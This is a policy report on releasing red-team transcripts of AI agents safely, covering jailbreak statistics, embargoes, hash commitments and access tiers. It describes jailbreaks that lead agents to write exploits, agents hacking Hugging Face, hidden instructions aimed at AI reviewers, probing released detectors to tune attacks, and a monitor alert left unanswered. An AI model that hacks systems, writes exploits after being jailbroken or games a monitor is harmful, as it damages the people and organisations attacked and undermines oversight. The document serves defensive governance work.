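| Tester's method | Transcripts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering the agent | 400 | 24 |
| Claiming to be the agent's developer | 600 | 126 |
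| Adding a particular 20-word sentence, printed in full | 1,000 | 740 |

Every count is well above the minimum of five or ten that most statistical data holders require, but anyone who reads the last row learns a jailbreak that worked 74% of the time. Rounding the 740 wouldn't help, because the label would still reveal the jailbreak. A minimum count protects patients because individuals are harder to identify in a larger group, but a larger count for a jailbreak is better evidence that the attack is reliable.

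Counting transcripts may not protect the testers, since one person could have produced all 400 in the first row. A checker who is worried about privacy should count testers instead.

The checker therefore has to ask what a reader could do with a result, as well as whom it identifies. MLCommons grades models' answers using a scale from Maple and colleagues. An answer scores 0 for "enablement" if it gives no help with a harmful act, 1 if it gives background or common knowledge, and 2 if it gives specific, reusable information that materially helps. A checker could grade results the same way. The row on flattery would probably score 1, and the last row would score 2.

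Reviewers who grade results one at a time can miss what a reader could learn by combining two. Suppose one paper reports that agents broke into a test network in 600 of 1,000 runs. A later paper leaves out the runs involving a certain email program and reports 12 successes in 400. Subtraction gives 588 successes in the 600 runs with that program, so an attacker knows which software to examine. Rounding the counts would not hide this pattern, though it hid the care-home resident in the epidemiologist's tables.

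### What each kind of output can give away

| Output | What an attacker could gain | Possible treatment | What other researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Which product to attack, and how | Combine products and use general labels | Comparisons between products |
| Descriptions of attack types | An idea from which to rebuild the attack | Name the safeguard it defeated, but leave out the steps | The detail needed to repeat the study |
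| Quoted excerpts | Exact wording, or clues in the chain of thought | Replace dangerous passages and mark the changes | Evidence of how the agent reacted to particular words |
| Detection tools | A private way to test attacks | Run the tool as a monitored service | The chance to inspect or adapt it |
| Attack code | An attack that is ready to use | Send it only to people who can fix the flaw | Independent confirmation that it works |
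| Trained models | New attacks on demand | Keep the model inside and release measurements | The chance to test other systems with it |

How strictly to apply these treatments depends on the harm. For each type of harm in its benchmark, MLCommons considered how severe, widespread and reversible it could be, whether the content has any lawful use, and how skilled the likely attackers are. It also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. This last factor favors stricter treatment of exploits, because someone who has the method needs little more than a computer.

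An attacker can use a released detection tool for practice, even though such tools look like the safest item in the table because defenders use them. Suppose a tool misses one attack in ten, independently each time. An attacker who writes 50 versions of an attack then has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) that at least one gets through. If the attacker tried all 50 on the live system, the developer might notice and close the account. With a copy of the tool, the attacker can find the version that works without alerting anyone.

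MLCommons had a related concern, that developers would tune their systems to score well with its AI judge. It therefore published the judge's design, scoring rules and error rates but withheld the judge's models and prompts.

GRAIMATTER and SACRO address attacks that try to recover personal records from trained models. A model trained on exploit transcripts could pass their tests and still be dangerous, because it may have learned how to attack without memorising any transcript.

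### One request, four decisions

Suppose the team asks to export the table, ten excerpts, a classifier that labels messages as attacks or ordinary requests, and a model that writes new attacks. The agent's developer hasn't yet blocked the 20-word sentence.

The team can release the table today if it changes the last label to "adding a fixed sentence". The table would still show the main finding, that this method works far better than flattery. Other researchers can't repeat the test until the team publishes the sentence, but the team should wait until the developer has blocked it. If the table had separate columns for several agents on the market, the checker would also have reason to combine them for now, because a column in which nearly every attack succeeded would show attackers which agent to target first. Customers need that column too, so the team should be able to publish it after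 the developers have had time to respond.

The team needs to decide on each of the ten excerpts separately. Six show the agent refusing ordinary attacks, and the team can release them once the checker has searched them for names. Two contain the 20-word sentence, and one quotes a customer's complaint. The team can replace the sentence with a marked description and the complaint with an invented one. The last excerpt includes chain of thought in which the agent explains an unfixed flaw in a software library, so the team has to hold it back until the library's maintainers have fixed the flaw. The paper should state how many excerpts the team changed or held back, because readers may otherwise think the sessions were tamer than they were.

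The data holder can give the classifier to the developer for immediate use and let other approved users send messages to a copy that the data holder runs, but it should not offer the classifier as a download. The service should limit how many messages each user can test and look for people who keep submitting small variations. The drawback for defenders is that a company may not want to send its customers' messages to somebody else's server. If the classifier only recognised attacks that developers had already blocked, an open release would probably do more good than harm.

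The checker should refuse to release the attack-writing model. The team can't redact a model the way it can redact an excerpt, and blocking the 20-word sentence wouldn't make the model harmless, because the model could write another. The team can still run the model against different defences inside the environment and export the scores, or send the developer a sample of its attacks.

Attack-writing programs already exist, so releasing one more may add little risk. The team could test this by comparing its model with a public one against the same defences. If its model did no better, releasing it would be less dangerous, but other researchers would also lose little by using the public one.

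### Telling the developer first

Several of these decisions are to delay release, which checkers of health statistics rarely need to do. Computer-security researchers have a procedure for this called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, accepts an embargo while they work on it, and then publishes. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes this as a compromise between those who think publishing flaws gives attackers instructions and those who think publicity helps users protect themselves and pushes companies to act. According to *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026), the usual advice is to wait 30 days after a timely fix before publishing technical details.

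This procedure suits AI systems less well, because a developer may be unable to fix a jailbreak completely and people may disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a flaw. The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore has separate rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, useful to malicious people in the near term, and fixable in practice. It generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first. For publicly available systems, it generally publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is making a real effort and the two agree on a longer delay. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about behavioural flaws, such as deception, excessive flattery of users, and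 awareness of being tested. One reason is that early publicity about these flaws may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers.

Under these rules, researchers would publish different results from the forty-turn session at different times. The exploit is an ordinary security flaw, so the library's maintainers should hear about it first. The jailbreak probably counts as a security vulnerability too, since it works for many other requests and Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in that category. The agent's speculation about whether it was in a test is a behavioural flaw, so a team could publish a study of it before the library is fixed.

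If a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, a jailbreak that nobody can fix may fall outside the definition, although it is more dangerous than one a developer can block in a week. Transluce covers this case with an exception for information that would do more harm than good, particularly about open-weight models and other systems that nobody can patch. It may also withhold some attack wordings so that it can later test whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the examples in the report. Transluce warns that confidentiality agreements may stop it from following the policy, which matters for transcripts because developers who let outsiders read them often reserve a right to redact what the outsiders publish.

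#### Who should receive the report?

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a researcher who reports it to one company can't assume the others will hear about it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. One form has 7 fields and another has 53. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects five companies may have to fill in five different forms.

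FLARE-AI is their attempt at a single form for reporting flaws. It defines a flaw, partly following a 2025 paper that Longpre also led, as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a stated or implied safety or security policy. Only six fields are compulsory. The researcher can then download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The form also asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, because possessing or submitting the evidence may itself be a crime. If it does, the form rejects the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Anyone checking transcripts needs the same rule, because neither redaction nor an embargo can make such an excerpt suitable for release.

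Sending a report to more developers gets more systems fixed, but it also creates more places where an unfixed flaw could leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally by default. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where organisations subscribe to labels, such as a model's name, so that every report wouldn't have to go to everyone. Longpre and colleagues tried prototypes with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

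Faster reporting may not help much if the people who write the fixes are already overwhelmed. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the reports were only days old, so the share will probably rise. An embargo with a fixed end date may expose a flaw before anyone has had time to repair it, but waiting for a fix could delay release indefinitely. For the team's table, a checker could release the general finding after 60 days in any case and withhold the sentence until the developer has blocked it.

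Some flaws have no single developer to notify. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, they cannot be patched, and everyone needs to move to newer standards, which the two companies plan to do by mid-2027. The announcement gave the public a reason to move quickly without showing attackers the method, but outsiders have to take the finding on trust.

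### Proving a finding without publishing it

Researchers who accept an embargo may lose credit for a finding if someone else publishes it first, and they can't easily prove that they already had it. They can solve this problem by publishing a hash of the written finding when the embargo starts and the document itself when it ends, so that anyone can check that the two match.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Verifiable Homomorphic Linear Combinations in Multi-Instance Time-Lock Puzzles* (2024) gives its two main properties as hiding (nobody can learn the message from the commitment) and binding (the researcher can't later swap in a different message). A plain hash may fail to hide a short secret. If a researcher hashed only the name of the flawed library, an attacker could hash the names of all popular libraries and look for a match. Adding a salt, a random string that the researcher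 keeps secret until the end, prevents this. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which uses commitments to test predictions about science, adds 16 random bytes to each entry, making the salt infeasible to guess.

Anthropic uses commitments for the software flaws its models find. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers the project's name, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it. Readers see more at each stage:

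| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainers | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the embargo | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the full document behind the hash |

The public list had 7,349 entries in November. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, someone could commit to a hundred guesses, reveal the one that turned out right and delete the rest.

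The dates on the list are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first published the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the finding existed by the time someone outside Anthropic saw or saved its hash. The *Sealed bets* project avoids this problem by recording fingerprints of its hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that no single organisation controls.

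Commitments could also address the concern that the team chose the ten most dramatic excerpts. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the owner of a private collection commits to every item separately, and a public source of random numbers then determines which items to reveal. Anything the owner chooses to add carries a separate label. With exploit transcripts, the checker would have to clear the candidates before the draw, which might otherwise select an unfixed exploit. The sample would then represent only the cleared candidates, so the team should report how many the checker removed.

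Unlike a commitment, a zero-knowledge proof can sometimes show that a finding is correct, because it lets anyone confirm a claim without learning the secret behind it. In March 2026 Google published one to show that it had a much more efficient design for breaking the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies on a future quantum computer, while keeping the design secret. Two weeks later Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's software to forge a proof of an even better design, and the forgery passed Google's check. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims are unaffected.

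Google's secret lasted about two months. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, recounts how a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, published designs that roughly matched Google's. Craig Gidney, who created the originals, said that the key technique was already in the team's earlier papers and that knowing a solution existed helped anyone looking for one. He now thinks Google should have published its designs. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he argues that defenders need to know what resources an attack requires.

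A checker should therefore treat "an agent broke into this product" as useful information even if the paper leaves out how. But the harm from early rediscovery varies greatly. The French paper posed no immediate danger because no quantum computer can yet run Google's design, whereas someone who rediscovered the flaw in the forty-turn session could use it immediately.

### Who is competent to check?

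Checking the team's request takes several kinds of expertise. A statistician can spot a table row whose data all came from one tester, but may not notice that a paragraph of reasoning describes an exploit. A security specialist would notice the exploit but might overlook information about the customer. Someone also has to know which jailbreaks still work. The developer is usually the best source for this, although it may have its own reasons for wanting a result withheld.

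Specialists who can check these results are scarce. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to review the flaws its models find, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the whole programme. A data holder with a busy archive would probably compete for the same specialists.

Giving every specialist a veto would catch more dangerous results but also block more harmless ones. If three specialists each independently block one safe result in ten, together they will block 27% of safe results. It makes more sense to let each specialist decide the question they understand and to refer only disputed cases to someone else.

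The nearest evidence, from the MLCommons benchmark, suggests that two competent checkers could easily disagree about the description of an attack. Nine people independently graded the same 40 answers from AI models. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe overall, but only 0.63 on how much practical help it gave, which is closer to what a checker of exploit results has to judge. The sample is small, and grading a chatbot's answer isn't the same as grading a research result.

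Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether the jailbreak still works, and checkers can settle those with a test. Others are about what attackers would do. Ritchie's method for statistics, in which the checker describes a plausible chain of events that ends in harm, would help with these. A checker who wants to refuse a result should be able to say who could use it, for what, and what else they would need.

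### Can AI do the checking?

Direct tests of how well AI models check results before release are hard to find. MLCommons tested AI judges on a related task, deciding whether a model's answer to an attack was harmful. Its best combination of judges passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful.

Suppose a judge with the same error rates screened 1,000 files, of which 50 contained a usable attack. It would flag about 402 files, including 42 of the dangerous ones. If people checked only the flagged files, they would read about 60% fewer, but eight files with usable attacks would be released unread. These error rates are much too high for an AI judge to approve files by itself. It could still help as an extra check if people also read every file.

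A stronger model may do better than the measured rates suggest. MLCommons compared its judges with labels mostly from one person, and some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be that person's. Models are also good at recognising real software flaws. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidate flaws they reviewed from Anthropic's models. But that figure doesn't measure how often the models miss a real flaw, which is the worst mistake a checker can make.

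Text in a file can also mislead an AI checker, just as it can mislead a model that searches transcripts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a study of AI models that review scientific papers, describes instructions hidden from people but readable by a model, such as white text on a white page. Converting every file to plain text before the check would make white text visible to human readers, but it wouldn't help them spot instructions that look like an ordinary quotation from a transcript.

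A data holder could test its human and AI checkers together by mixing outputs with known dangers into the normal queue and recording which ones each checker missed. For a few important releases, it could also measure usefulness to attackers directly by giving one group of security specialists the proposed paper and another group only public information, then comparing how many in each group could build a working attack within a week. This would cost too much for a routine table but would be reasonable before releasing a trained model that cannot be withdrawn afterward.

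## How should transcripts be sorted into tiers, and when should they move?

A data holder with thousands of transcripts can't debate each one from scratch. It needs written tests for each tier, clear enough that two staff members would usually put the same transcript in the same tier. There seems to be no established scheme for red-team transcripts, but data archives, security teams, biologists and AI evaluators have all worked on schemes for their own material.

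### Four existing schemes

The UK Data Service sorts its collections mainly by how easily someone could identify the people in them. Its *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) defines data as open if it isn't about individuals, if nobody could identify them from it, or if they have consented to public disclosure. Data is safeguarded if it is about individuals but the risk of identifying them is "sufficiently remote", and controlled if it is personal data or is particularly sensitive, "commercially or otherwise".

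Anyone can download open data. For safeguarded data, users must register and accept a licence. The UK Data Service's *Access levels and conditions* adds three stricter versions of safeguarded access, in which the depositor sets extra conditions, approves each request or requires a special licence. Only accredited researchers with an approved project can use controlled data, and only in a secure environment. According to the UK Data Archive's *Information security*, the three tiers also apply to interviews and other text. But an exploit contains no personal data, so staff would have to rely on the guide's words "or otherwise" to classify it as controlled, and the guide has no test for how dangerous an exploit is.

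The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) sorts information by who may receive it. Computer-security teams use it to tell one another how widely they may share a warning. FIRST, an international association of these teams, maintains the protocol. The current version is 2.0, approved in August 2022, according to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The table follows FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

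| Label | Who may receive the information | When the sender may use the label |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients | Acting on it would seriously risk someone's privacy, reputation or operations |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | Recipients need help to act on it, but wider sharing is risky |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | As for AMBER, but the sender wants to exclude clients |
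| GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not public channels | It would help the community to know |
| CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

The labels would suit a report to the maintainers of the library in the forty-turn session. Under RED, the person who received the exploit could not show it to the colleague who has to write the fix. Under AMBER+STRICT, the team could work on it, and under AMBER they could also warn their clients. But FIRST calls TLP "not a formal classification scheme". TLP has no rules on encryption or handling and relies on recipients to respect the label.

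*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data by hazard into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. A shorter version appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None required |
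| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new hosts, survive outside them or evade detection | Proof of the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, harmful or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
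| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening beforehand, in a secure research environment |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data for the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2, and both did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting them. But the levels are based on the assumption that the most dangerous abilities require data on what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme would need revision if models could gain those abilities from sequences alone.

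RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix sorts by depth of access. Hurel and colleagues developed it with experts for outsiders who evaluate closed models, meaning models whose developers don't release the files. It uses three access levels:

- AL1, or black-box access, lets evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, with only basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access, adds partial access to the model's internals, more detailed documentation and sometimes the ability to retrain the model.
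- AL3, or white-box access, includes the model's weights, its training data and full documentation.

The matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model. The rating is high if the access is a main means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main means, and low if it contributes only slightly or indirectly.

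Transcripts fit best under "evaluation data and results", which the matrix rates high for accidental exposure, medium for jailbreaks and low for weaponisation (the use of a model's abilities to do real harm). The low rating may be right for a table of test scores, but it seems wrong for the forty-turn session, because anyone could use the exploit without access to the model. The matrix mainly covers dangers to the model and its developer. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification. One transcript can also fall under two access levels, since a model's final answers are AL1 and its raw chain of thought is AL2.

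### Five criteria for transcripts

A transcript scheme can borrow a test for identifiability from the UK Data Service's tiers and a test for severity from the BDLs. RUSI's definitions of high, medium and low in effect test how easily someone could reuse the material, because they measure how much harder the attack would be without it. TLP adds the question of who could act on the information. None of the four tests whether anyone has fixed the flaw, which matters a great deal for exploits.

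The table gives one possible way to score a transcript.

| Score | Severity of misuse | Ease of reuse | Is there a fix? | Identifiability | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No real harm | Common knowledge | Yes, and almost everyone has it | No real person, or the person has agreed | Open download |
| 1 | Minor harm | An idea that needs weeks of expert work | Yes, and most users have it | Identification is very unlikely | Gated download |
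| 2 | Serious harm to a few people or one organisation | A description that a skilled reader or an AI model could complete | Yes, but many users lack it | Someone is named or easy to trace | Secure research environment |
| 3 | Serious harm to many people | Ready to use | No | Someone is traceable and could be in danger | A few named readers in that environment |

An attack is most dangerous when it would do serious harm, is easy to reuse and has no fix. If any of these is missing, the danger is much smaller, so the lowest of the three scores can stand for the hazard. Identifiability is a separate danger, so the tier should follow whichever is higher:

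tier = max(min(severity, reuse, fix), identifiability).

Averaging the four scores would be a mistake. An unfixed exploit with nobody's name in it scores 3, 3, 3 and 0, which averages 2.25. That would put it in the secure environment, where perhaps hundreds of people could read it, even though the lack of names doesn't make the exploit safer.

The formula is too lenient for the worst harms. A partial method for making a pandemic virus might score only 1 for reuse because a specialist would need weeks to complete it, and the formula would then allow a gated download. But the next AI model might complete it in an hour. For harms on that scale, the data holder should restrict the material regardless of its reuse score.

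The fifth criterion, whether the parts can be separated, determines whether staff score the whole file or each passage. The UK Data Service already splits some collections, putting the confidential part under controlled access and the rest under standard access, according to its *Data Protection*.

### Sorting the forty-turn session

If the forty-turn session is kept as a single file, it must go in the strictest tier that any part of it needs, which is open to only a few named readers. A researcher who wanted to study the refusal at turn 15 would then need the same permission as someone checking the exploit. The table scores the parts separately.

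| Part | Severity, reuse, fix | Identifiability | First tier | What would move it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's name | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Secure environment | Her consent, or a number in its place |
| Customer's email, turn 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Secure environment | An invented email in its place |
| Access key, turn 9 | 2, 3, 3 | 0 | Secure environment | Cancelling the key |
| Refusal at turn 15 and grade at turn 40 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Open download | Already in the lowest tier |
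| Jailbreak, turns 16 to 21, and the tester's note on why it worked | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | Named readers | Blocking the jailbreak and its close variants |
| Exploit, turns 22 to 36 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | Named readers | A fix that users have installed |

Staff could reasonably disagree about the jailbreak's score. It gets a 3 for severity here because it works for many other requests and led this agent to write an exploit. The same wording should score lower if it only made a chatbot swear.

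The data holder can deal with the name, the email and the key on the first day. Turns 1 to 15 and 37 to 40 (19 of the 40 turns) can then be open, once someone has checked what they reveal about the rest. For instance, if the agent listed the installed software at turn 12, the list could help an attacker guess which library has the flaw.

The chain of thought is the hardest part to separate because it runs through the whole session. Passages that explain the flaw belong in the same tier as the exploit, and passages that mention the customer need the same edits as the email. The developer may also want to restrict the remaining reasoning as a trade secret. The data holder should record the trade-secret claim separately, because a fix for the library would end only the safety restriction.

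Splitting takes staff time, but the alternative gets worse as transcripts get longer. Suppose each turn has a 2% chance, independently of the others, of containing something that only named readers may see. The chance that a whole transcript must go in the strictest tier is then

1 − 0.98^*n*,

where *n* is the number of turns. This is 55% for 40 turns and 98% for 200. The true figures would probably be lower, because dangerous turns tend to come in clusters. Even so, a data holder that never splits files will lock away most of its long agent transcripts because of a few passages.

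Some research needs the whole session. For example, a study of how the six persuasive messages led to the exploit can't use a version that omits the messages or the exploit. The data holder should keep one complete copy in the strictest tier and mark every gap in the other copies, so that researchers know what to request.

### When should a transcript move?

The exploit can move down in stages. Its fix score drops from 3 to 2 when the maintainers publish a fix, then to 1 and 0 as users install it. The jailbreak can move down once the developer has blocked it, but staff should first try reworded versions on current models. If someone else publishes the exploit, restricting the transcript no longer protects much, although the transcript may still contain other attacks.

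Material should move up when it becomes dangerous in combination with something else. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* describes an argument that biological work can comply with the rules at every step and still produce an unsafe result. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends judging the abilities that emerge when data, models and other components are combined. Suppose one transcript shows how to crash a mail program and another shows how to use that kind of crash to take control of the computer. Each might score 1 for reuse, but a reader with both would have most of an attack. Staff should therefore search the archive for other transcripts that involve the same product before moving one down.

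A new model can also make old material more dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The weakness had been in the design all along. A transcript of an older agent finding a flaw but failing to exploit it may look harmless, but a stronger model might complete the attack. A data holder could test this by giving each major new model a sample of old failed attacks and counting how many it completes. It should also retest de-identified transcripts, since newer models may be better at identifying the people in them.

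#### Why a move down is usually permanent

Moving a transcript to a more restricted tier doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, a language model. Someone then posted the whole model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and stricter approval of new applicants could not remove those public copies. Hurel and colleagues use the case as an example of accidental exposure.

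Asking people to delete their copies helps only if they all do. If 200 researchers have downloaded a transcript and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99^200, or 13%. The UK Data Service requires users of its special-licence data to return a form confirming that they have destroyed their copies. The form makes people accountable but can't prove that no copy remains.

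Moving a transcript down is safer if the data holder starts with steps it can reverse. It can first let more researchers read the transcript inside the secure environment, where it can still close their accounts. Some may remember a short jailbreak, but they won't have the whole file. If nothing goes wrong and no new danger appears, the data holder can then allow gated downloads and later open ones. The biosecurity proposal covers only newly created data, which avoids part of this problem but leaves existing public data unrestricted.

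### The top tier, where researchers see nothing

A few findings may be too sensitive to share even with a handful of named readers. The clearest recent example is the joint statement of 5 December 2026 by Anthropic and OpenAI on the cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening safeguards so that those models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

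The case for secrecy is strong because defenders don't need the details. An organisation can switch to the newer cryptographic standards, which use different mathematics, without knowing how the attack on the old ones works, whereas the maintainers of a software library have to see an exploit before they can fix the flaw. Sharing the method with outside researchers would add to the risk without speeding up the switch. This suggests reserving the top tier for cases where the harm would be severe and widespread, no quick fix exists, and people can protect themselves without seeing the material. The exploit in the forty-turn session doesn't meet the last condition, so it belongs with named readers.

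By contrast, Anthropic published its July findings, which were attacks on HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic says neither attack affects any system currently in use. Publishing the attacks lets outsiders check them. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The public can't check the December findings this way.

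Secrecy also caused confusion. The US government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, three days before the companies explained them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. More detail might have calmed people whose systems weren't affected, but it might also have helped attackers work out where to look.

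A data holder that uses a top tier should still publish a notice saying that the material exists, what people should do, who already knows and when it will review the decision. The joint statement covers the first two and says that the US government has been told, but it gives no date or condition for releasing the methods. A natural time to reconsider would be when the switch to new standards is complete. However, if the weaknesses affect encryption, someone who recorded messages before the switch might still be able to read them after it.

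Secrecy may not last that long anyway, because the two companies made their discoveries separately, and they point out that labs outside America are doing such research too. The top tier gives people time, which is most useful if they use it to protect themselves.

### Over-classification, delay and exclusion

Over-classification means putting material in a stricter tier than it needs. Staff have an incentive to do this because they may be blamed for releasing a dangerous transcript but will rarely hear about a harmless one they restricted. The researchers who could have used it may not know it exists.

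Vague tests make the problem worse. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US rules that require scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Their own levels use the same phrase, but they call the levels preliminary and want an expert board to write objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. The scores for transcripts have the same weakness because people will disagree about what counts as "serious harm". A data holder could have two people independently score the same sample of transcripts and measure how often they disagree. It could also rescore some restricted transcripts each year and publish the share that should have been in a lower tier.

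Another remedy is to give every restriction an expiry date, so that someone has to justify renewing it. But if staff are too busy to review a transcript in time, automatic release could put an exploit that still works on the internet for good. It would be safer for the expiry date to trigger an outside review.

The committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to consider a request, and researchers find it difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. Both would suit transcripts too, but a request that misses its deadline should go to the neutral body rather than be granted automatically.

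Delay does the most damage in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports this but doubts that a committee could act quickly enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A committee would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

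The same could happen with an exploit. Once criminals start using it, every company that runs the library needs to know how to detect the attack, but the exploit is also most dangerous then, because many systems are still unprotected. The data holder should decide in advance what it will release in that situation. For example, it could send out the signs of an attack within hours and restrict the working code to the named readers.

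Strict tiers can also exclude people for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. The UK Data Service requires users of special-licence data to work on a device their institution owns and, unless the Service agrees otherwise, at the institution's address. Some depositors accept only people in the UK or in countries whose data protection the UK considers adequate, or only people at universities and colleges. An independent researcher, or a small group in an excluded country, may be unable to apply. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning that overly strict policies on AI access could "centralise power and stifle critical research".

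Shared facilities can reduce this problem. The UK Data Service lets people use controlled data in secure booths at institutions around the UK and, for some collections, at terminals in an international network. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a secure platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees supporting its running costs. The fees would have to stay low to avoid excluding the same laboratories again.

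Small data holders face burdens too. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, observes that universities reward researchers for publishing papers and open software but give them little credit for maintaining a controlled service for years. A university laboratory with 500 transcripts may therefore post them all online or release none, even if most belong in the middle tiers.

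## Who should control access: the developer, a regulator or an independent host?

Whatever tiers a data holder uses, someone has to choose the transcripts, admit the readers and approve what they publish. For red-team transcripts, the company that built the model usually does this. It knows the material best, but researchers often want to study the company's own conduct.

Suppose the forty-turn session also recorded that the developer's monitoring system flagged the attack at turn 18 and that nobody responded. The developer could redact this, arguing that it would help attackers work out how the monitor operates. That might be a good reason, but the redaction would also hide the most embarrassing fact in the file. An outsider couldn't tell which motive was stronger, and the employee who made the redaction might not know either.

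A company can also hide failures without redacting anything, by choosing which transcripts to share. If 20 transcripts in an archive of 10,000 show a serious failure, a researcher who reads 300 drawn at random has a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.97^20), and one who reads 1,300 has a 94% chance. If the company picks the 300, nobody outside can calculate the chance, because it depends on how the company picked them.

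### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The best-documented case of access on a developer's terms is METR's review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days. The original plan was a single two-day visit. After the team asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together, the company invited it back to clarify this and run more experiments. METR's second report noted that the data was still incomplete, so OpenAI arranged a third visit and supplied a broader set. The team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought.

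METR says the broader data greatly strengthened its report, but it had no right to that data. If OpenAI had declined to arrange the second and third visits, METR could only have published a weaker report and explained why. OpenAI also set the dates that the review covered, and the agreed scope left out the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report on the incident, which METR didn't check or see before publication.

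METR and OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general. OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public, and it used this right to limit METR to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. When OpenAI redacted something, the two tried to agree on how to tell readers what kind of information was missing. A statement at the top of the report covers any important redactions they couldn't agree how to describe. METR had used a similar statement in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access.

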